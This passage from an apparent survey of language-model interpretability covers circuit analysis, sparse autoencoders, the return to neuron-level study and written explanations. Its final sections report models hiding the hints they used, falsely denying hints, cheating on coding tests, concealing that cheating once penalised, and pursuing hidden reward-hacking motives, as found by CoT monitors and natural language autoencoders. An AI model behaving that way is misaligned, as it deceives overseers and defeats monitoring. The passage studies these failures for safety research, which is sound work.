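Even analyzing whole components may not produce a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. One interpretation might be "either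 input, but not both" and another "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network, all of which passed the interchange test perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of an LLM, so it is unclear how far the result applies to LLMs. The circuits also only had to reproduce the output with everything else deleted, which is a weak test, and Wang's completeness criterion would probably rule out many of them. Jain and Wallace had raised much the same difficulty in 2019, when they found that many sets of attention weights gave the same prediction, so matching the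 prediction did not prove that an explanation was unique.

Formal verification has so far been applied to only part of this work. Researchers who trace circuits in larger models often replace MLP layers with networks that are easier to interpret and study the modified model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove upper bounds on how far a replacement can differ from the original layer within a region around a given input. On GPT-2, the gap widened so much in later layers that they doubted the interpretations meant much. Special training lowered the proven bound by about 90% for one replacement network.

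According to Ladner and Althoff, these are the first formal guarantees of this kind for LLMs, but they don't prove that circuit analysis must fail. They cover one layer at a time because the verification software can't yet handle a whole model. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing a single word with a synonym could change many of the most active features in a replacement network. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of those paraphrases.

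### A common test for circuits

Until recently, each team mostly tested its circuits in its own way. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) complain that most studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) gives every method the same models, tasks and pairs of inputs. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the test data is secret.

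MIB scores a circuit with the recovery formula from the start of this section, applied to a whole circuit:

> f = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component patched. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used such scores for two different purposes, so they defined two measures. Both use circuits of many sizes, so a method can't gain by choosing a convenient size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. If a circuit leaves out the heads that make the right answer less likely, f may rise to 1.5. This improves CPR, because the circuit does the task better, but worsens CMD, because the circuit behaves less like the model.

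BlackboxNLP built a competition on the benchmark. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) invited methods for finding circuits and, in a separate track, for finding variables inside activations. Three teams entered the first track and one entered the second. These are some of the scores that Arad and colleagues report for the IOI task:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen 2.5 |
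|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | not given | not given |
| Exact patching of each connection | not given | not given | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| The same with integrated gradients (token vectors) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Entry: average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
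| Entry: drop connections with unstable scores | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Entry: score whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Integrated gradients improved CPR on Qwen from 0.26 to 1.63. It beat exact patching there, which is possible because exact patching tests each connection alone and misses how connections work together. Attribution patching did much worse on GPT-2 with average activations than with the paired prompt. This confirms that the replacement value matters, but the benchmark also evaluates circuits with paired prompts, so it favours methods that use them. Scoring whole paths did very well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen, and Arad and colleagues found no clear winner overall.

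A low CMD also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to do the IOI task using a circuit they knew in advance, much as Bastings and colleagues had planted shortcuts to test saliency. Attribution patching with integrated gradients over token vectors got an AUROC of 0.71 at ranking the true connections above the others, and the best method that Arad and colleagues list got 0.81. Both scores are far from perfect, even though the circuits these methods find in GPT-2 reproduce its behaviour almost exactly.

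In the second track, a method must find the part of an activation that represents a given variable, such as the continent of a city. Researchers test the method by swapping that part between two prompts and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should. In the original benchmark, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation. The only team to enter the track added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama 3.1, the simpler version of the team's method raised the average success rate from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries, but did not improve results on carrying the one in addition.

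Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method of this kind can find variables that the model doesn't contain, much as probes can memorise their labels. They ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the model contains these variables. Hewitt and Liang's random labels would be one place to start. If the method can also make swaps work for a made-up variable, its success with continents is much weaker evidence about the model.

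## From single neurons to learned features and back

Circuit studies often treat a whole attention head or MLP layer as one component, but an MLP layer has thousands of neurons and may do many jobs at once, so researchers have also looked for smaller units that each do one job. NLP researchers began with single neurons. Around 2023, much of the mechanistic interpretability community gave up on neurons and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find better units, but several teams went back to neurons in late 2026.

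### Neurons for sentiment and number

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One unit had a high value for praise and a low one for criticism, although the training data had no sentiment labels. Using that unit alone, they could classify about 92% of IMDb film reviews correctly, almost as many as with all 4,096. By fixing its value, they could make the model write favourable or hostile reviews.

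Similarly, Lakretz and colleagues found in 2019 that an LSTM trained to predict the next word relied mostly on two units to store whether a distant subject was singular or plural.

Few units are this easy to spot, so researchers developed ways to rank them. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and ranked neurons by the size of their probe weights. They also proposed a ranking that needs no labels, based on correlations between neurons in separately trained networks. Bau and colleagues applied this idea to translation models and could sometimes change a translation's tense by changing the values of a few neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that some properties, such as being an interjection, depend on few neurons, while others, such as being a verb,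 are spread over many.

In studies of transformers like BERT, "neuron" usually meant one of the 768 numbers in a hidden state, not a neuron inside an MLP. Unlike MLP neurons, these numbers are not natural units.

### The BERT illusion

A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with four datasets instead of one. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would probably have been confident about what neuron 221 represents.

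Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators in a pair found a pattern for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also found one for 82% of random directions in BERT's activation space. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

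Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so changing the dataset changes which sentences are grouped together. The annotators also contributed, with one finding patterns in 56% of the directions and another reporting 40 patterns in 25 directions.

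Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This trend held in all four datasets for 1.9% of word-neuron pairs. By chance, it would appear about 1.7% of the time in a single dataset and far less than once in a million times in all four.

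They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets, and some later work did so. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) cites the illusion, studies only neurons that promote one particular next token, and checks that each neuron's examples come from at least two parts of a varied corpus.

### What a neuron encodes and what the model uses

The neuron rankings were also hard to evaluate. Researchers usually tested a ranking by giving a probe only the top neurons, say 50, and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that high accuracy may be due to the probe instead of the ranking. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in a multilingual BERT. In many of them, one type of probe was more accurate with a random or deliberately reversed ranking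 than another type was with its own best ranking. The more accurate probe often had lower selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's measure, so it had partly memorised the words.

Antverg and Belinkov also asked whether BERT uses the neurons that a ranking selects. They learned little from setting neurons to zero, because in most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the model's predictions. They had more success moving neurons' values towards their average for the opposite property, for example from masculine to feminine. Doing this to 50 neurons in layer 2 made the model predict the right Spanish word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing the same 50 neurons never did.

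The simplest ranking worked best for these interventions. It needs no probe and orders neurons by how much their average value differs between, for example, singular and plural words. For Spanish number in layer 12, it changed 40% of predictions as intended with 80 neurons, while the two probe-based rankings changed 23% and 16% with 150 and 140 neurons. Yet the simple ranking was usually the worst of the three at picking neurons for a probe. So the neurons that best *encode* a property are not always the ones the model *uses*, much as amnesic probing had found for whole hidden states.

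### More features than neurons

In the mechanistic interpretability community, the main objection to neurons as units of analysis was that so many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. In one small language model, one MLP neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) set out this hypothesis.

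Suppose a model has only two numbers with which to represent three features, A, B and C. It can place them at equal angles, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and read each one by taking a dot product with its direction:

| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
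| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model ignores negative readings, it can identify A perfectly when only A is active. With two active features the readings are half as strong, and with all three they fall to zero. The arrangement works only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. Korean text and web requests rarely occur on the same token, so their features can share space with little interference. But neither of the two numbers corresponds to a single feature. The first, for instance, is −0.5 for both B and C.

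An SAE tries to recover the features from the activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of mostly zero coefficients z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its coefficient:

> z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
>
> x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
>
> loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises large coefficients, with λ setting the balance. Suppose an activation is 3 times one direction plus 0.1 times another at right angles to it, and λ is 0.2. Using both directions gives no error and a penalty of 0.62. Leaving out the weaker one gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.61. Dropping a weak feature can therefore lower the loss even when the feature is real. Some newer SAEs instead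 keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

NLP researchers had done much of this before. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues turned word vectors into longer, sparser ones to get coordinates that people could interpret. In 2018, Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for the same purpose, in a method called SPINE. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied a related method, dictionary learning, to a transformer's activations. One of them, Bruno Olshausen, had used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond. Some of the SAE literature acknowledges this history. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites SPINE, and *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) cites Faruqui's work.

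This work became more ambitious in 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found many features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. They rated neurons and features on how well a person could explain them, with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature 12. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

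### SAEs for models that have learned nothing

Nobody can describe tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers automated the job. An LLM reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. Researchers then score the description by how well the LLM can use it to recognise other tokens that activate the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this score the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model noise in which a token had no consistent vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

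This is possible because a random transformer still represents different tokens differently, which also explains why random encoders had done so well with probes. A feature that is active only on the word "film" is easy to describe, and a model can produce it without any training. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. SAEs evidently do find something in a trained model that a random one lacks, but the average score doesn't show it.

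Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on a one-layer model in 2023, and the scores separated trained from random weights well. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in small models than in larger ones. Because the check worked on a toy model but not at larger sizes, there is good reason to repeat it each time.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, one widely used type accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another, which always keeps the same number of coefficients, recovered 99.9%. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features,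 that SAE recovered 43% and the other three types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. This bias is worrying for safety research, which often looks for rare behaviors.

They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In some, the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values. In others, the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from them. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on the standard tests:

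| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one property of an answer | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The directions in the version with limited movement were only partly random, since they could still move toward learned features. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but in a space of 2,304 dimensions a direction can do that and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it has learned. Even so, the results show that an SAE can do well on all four tests without finding the directions the model uses.

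### Known concepts and unknown ones

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs on practical tasks by training probes on a few SAE features instead of the whole activation, using more than 100 datasets. They focused on conditions where a good dictionary should help, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

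Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on the ordinary activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes on SAE features were clearly worse on the new kinds. The team cut back its SAE research as part of the strategy change Nanda and colleagues announced at the end of the year.

One likely reason is that an SAE loses information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the change in loss (the model's average prediction error) on a linear scale. Later improvements in loss take far more computation than early ones,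 so a small increase can be equivalent to removing much of the training.

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues replied to the negative results. If a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe trained on those labels should work better than an SAE. But an SAE needs no labels, so it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected cue in a dataset. This is a reasonable defence, and it fits the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which nobody had planned to find. Still, SAEs need to be compared with simpler methods for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues had used SAEs to find spurious correlations and faulty labels, and then got similar results with simpler methods.

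### The return to neurons

If SAE features are unreliable, researchers may have abandoned neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features.

Circuit researchers use transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to imitate an MLP layer, as more readable replacements for that layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that, in late layers, a substantial share of the active features closely matched single neurons of the original layer, both in what activated them and in what they added to the residual stream. Only these features had a stable counterpart in the MLP. The others varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values, which fits what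 Korznikov and colleagues suspected about SAEs.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued much more broadly that a neuron usually grows from one meaning into related ones. Cammarata had helped to find the early examples of polysemantic neurons in image models and now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread them. In one of his examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. In modern language models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and he acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

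Other evidence suggests that ordinary neurons are less interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains a model in which only the most active neurons can fire, and scores neurons by how well GPT-4o-mini's descriptions separate texts that activate them from texts that don't. The model's neurons scored 0.866, which was 43% better than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies that the ordinary neurons scored about 0.61. Guessing would score 0.5. But a low score can also come from a poor description, and GPT-4o-mini was a fairly weak model by 2026.

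### Goodfire's study of Qwen

Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In November 2026, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

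Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at a time. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. On every token, they kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations, positive or negative, and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

They then looked for each neuron's functions. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than comparing only the texts that activate it, and grouped its activations into "modes" with similar circuits. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For this part of the study, their baselines were random directions, over which BERT's neurons had shown no advantage.

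Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described the neurons in words. Given a description, a second model could distinguish with 95% accuracy between text that activates the neuron and random text. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The hardest test was simulation, in which a model given only a neuron's description predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. Removing a neuron damages the original model's predictions, and Tigges and colleagues measured how much of that damage the simulated values repaired where the neuron was strongly active. They repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this test. This is much stronger evidence than a description that merely sounds right, because the description has to capture enough of the neuron's behaviour to stand in for it.

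The 2.9% figure is harder to judge. According to a rough 2020 estimate by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, doubling the training computation lowers a model's loss by about 3.4%. By that measure, removing the weak activations undoes most of the gain from one doubling. This is a real drop in performance, though far smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for SAEs.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that Goodfire left one expert in each layer untouched, the one that is active on every token. If one counts it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The post also applies the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read an explanation with 286,000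 parts, although a circuit for one particular behaviour may need far fewer.

Goodfire benefits if customers believe that models are easy to interpret. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire had earlier used SAEs rather than neurons in an interface for Llama 3, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and it retired that demo in February 2026. The work by Arora's team and by Shabalin and Piotrowski, who are not at Goodfire, makes it less likely that the renewed interest in neurons is only marketing.

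### Do the new results answer the old warnings?

Goodfire's study deals fairly well with Antverg and Belinkov's warning that a model may encode information without using it. The study removes neurons or replaces their values with simulated ones and measures how the model's predictions change, so a neuron can't score well just because a probe could read something from it. The evidence from removing large numbers of neurons is weaker, because a model may tolerate losing neurons it normally uses if others carry the same information. BERT also tolerated the loss of 400 of the 768 numbers in layer 2.

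The BERT illusion applies less directly to Goodfire's work, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied numbers in the residual stream and Goodfire studies neurons inside MLPs. Another difference is that an MLP neuron always adds the same vector, so Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret that vector as well as what activates the neuron. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel, although the texts look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, they read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, so their method has the same blind spots, and a neuron that does unrelated jobs on *different* occasions could still pass this test.

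The advice to use several datasets remains the least settled part. Random text is an easy comparison for the 95% result. Goodfire describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only American states would probably distinguish most of the neuron's activating passages from random text, and a test on ordinary passages might never include a tornado. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The most direct way to address the 2021 result would be to write the descriptions from one kind of text and run the simulation test on another.

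## Explanations written in words

Goodfire's AI agents described a model's neurons in words. A language model can also write reasons for its own answers, and NLP researchers were training models to do this before prompting became common.

### Reasons learned from people

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, annotators wrote why the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is "neutral", and the annotator's reason is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." A saliency map could highlight the four nouns but could not express this reasoning.

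A model can learn to imitate human-written reasons without using them to choose its answers. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) examined two designs. In one, a pipeline, a first network reads the question and writes a reason, and a second network chooses the answer without seeing the question, so the reason has to affect the answer. But people write reasons for readers who know the question. On one set of common-sense questions, a network given only human-written reasons and the answer choices was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for a network that also saw the question.

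The more common design has one network write both the answer and the reason, with no guarantee that the two are connected. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the connection in T5, a model with 220 million parameters, by adding noise to the input's word vectors. Given a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, T5 still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason under moderate noise. With more noise, the answer and the reason broke down together, and the model wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". In a second test, they used gradients to find the words that mattered most for the answer, masked them and retrained the model. This made the reasons worse than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most for the reason also hurt the answers.

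T5 passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues considered passing them necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The noise test is fairly easy to pass because the answer and the reason depend on the same encoder, so enough noise would probably ruin both even if the reason had nothing to do with the choice of answer.

### Reasons on request

A user can ask an LLM to explain any of its answers, so nobody has to collect human-written reasons first. Singh and colleagues argued in 2024 that this widens what interpretability can offer. They cite interviews in which decision-makers, including doctors and policymakers, strongly preferred explanations they could question in a dialogue. A user can also split an explanation into many small requests and check each reply separately. And LLMs can explain patterns in a new dataset, which would make interpretability useful to scientists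 who don't care how the model works.

Singh and colleagues wanted researchers to judge explanations by whether they improve a real outcome, and thought asking people whether an explanation looks good was not very useful. They cited a review of studies in which explanations ranged from completely unhelpful to very useful.

Researchers suggested chain-of-thought prompting as a first remedy for made-up reasons. The model writes out its steps before it answers, so the steps can affect the answer, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

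### What the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the answer changed. Often the answer stayed the same, which showed that it had not depended on the altered steps.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, the right answer in every worked example was option (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models often followed these cues, and in the worst case average accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers with arguments about the question. The team read 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

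This design gives good evidence because the researcher knows a cause of the answer. If removing the cue changes the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention the cue has left out something important.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that seven ordinary LLMs rarely mentioned such cues. Reasoning models from Qwen, Google and DeepSeek, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mentioned them more often, though how often varied widely by type of cue. Anthropic then ran a larger study in 2025 with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. It counted only the cases where adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

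Anthropic also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. The evidence is mixed on whether models leave out hints to save space. In the DeepSeek study, when a model gave one response that mentioned the cue and one that didn't, the one that didn't was shorter in 69% to 82% of pairs, depending on the model. But Anthropic found that when the reasoning left out the hint, it was longer on average.

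*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one. This is worse than an omission because the statement is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation may leave out one cause and still correctly describe the steps that followed from it. Jacovi and Goldberg's point that every explanation simplifies also applies here, although omitting a hint that reversed the answer is a large simplification.

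A planted hint is also an unusually simple cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system called CHIVE to study behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looks for odd responses to real user prompts, edits the prompt in several ways, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had apparently misled the model, because the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

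Karvonen and colleagues have another reason to distrust results from planted hints alone. They cite a method for training models to explain themselves that gained 35 points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Their own approach uses CHIVE's experiments to train a model to predict whether a given edit would change its answer. This training carried over better to new kinds of prompt, including planted hints.

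### Incomplete but useful

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still help people catch misbehaviour, as long as it reveals the misbehaviour often enough. Researchers call this property monitorability. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, a monitor that read a coding model's chain of thought caught 95% of the model's attempts to cheat on tests, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

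The hint studies may also underestimate how well monitoring works, because a model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. A plan with ten dependent steps is much harder to carry out silently, since a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence before it must write a token. The evaluation organisation METR tested this in 2025 with hints complicated enough that models had to work through them. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint.

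This argument supports monitoring only while models need to write their reasoning down and have no incentive to disguise it. When OpenAI penalised its coding model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. According to reports in 2026, the written reasoning of two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, was also becoming less informative. If that trend continues, monitors will have to rely more on activations.

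### From an activation to a sentence

An activation oracle is an LLM trained to answer questions about another LLM's activations. A researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's input in place of a word's vector and asks, for example, what language the text is in. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, which took only 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

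Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and the answers mostly come from the text that produced the activation. This leads to what *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the surrounding text from the activation and uses that text to answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some existing tests, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the input text already revealed. An oracle can also make up an answer to a leading question, since it can guess what would sound right.

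Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented at Anthropic in May, need neither questions nor known answers. They use the same principle as sparse autoencoders, but with a few paragraphs of English in place of a list of coefficients:

1. Run a text through the target model and save one token's activation, h, usually from about two thirds of the way up.
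2. Give h to the *verbalizer*, a copy of the model that writes a description, z.
3. Give z alone to the *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer h came from, which produces a guess, ĥ.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, and train the reconstructor to make the error smaller. Then repeat with new activations.

> error = ‖h − ĥ‖²
>
> variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

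If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even to be English. The verbalizer writes English because both copies are first trained on guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be "thinking" at the end of each one. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from that style. In some early runs without this initial training, the text degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. To check for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

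### What auditors found with it

Anthropic used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained an obvious cue such as the word "vodka", and well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the team to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the responses, and they found such examples in the data.

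In another case, the team rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and used that answer instead of the tool's, and a separate analysis of the model's features supported this.

NLAs have also picked up signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so. The team read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding (where the model never voiced suspicion), 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% on real chats. The rate tended to fall when the team made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they steered the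 model towards or away from test awareness. It is only a relative measure, since on a test involving blackmail the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

The strictest trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor using an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had instilled it. Auditors with other tools did so in less than 3% of attempts. When the NLA was trained on a later layer, its explanations did not mention the motive.

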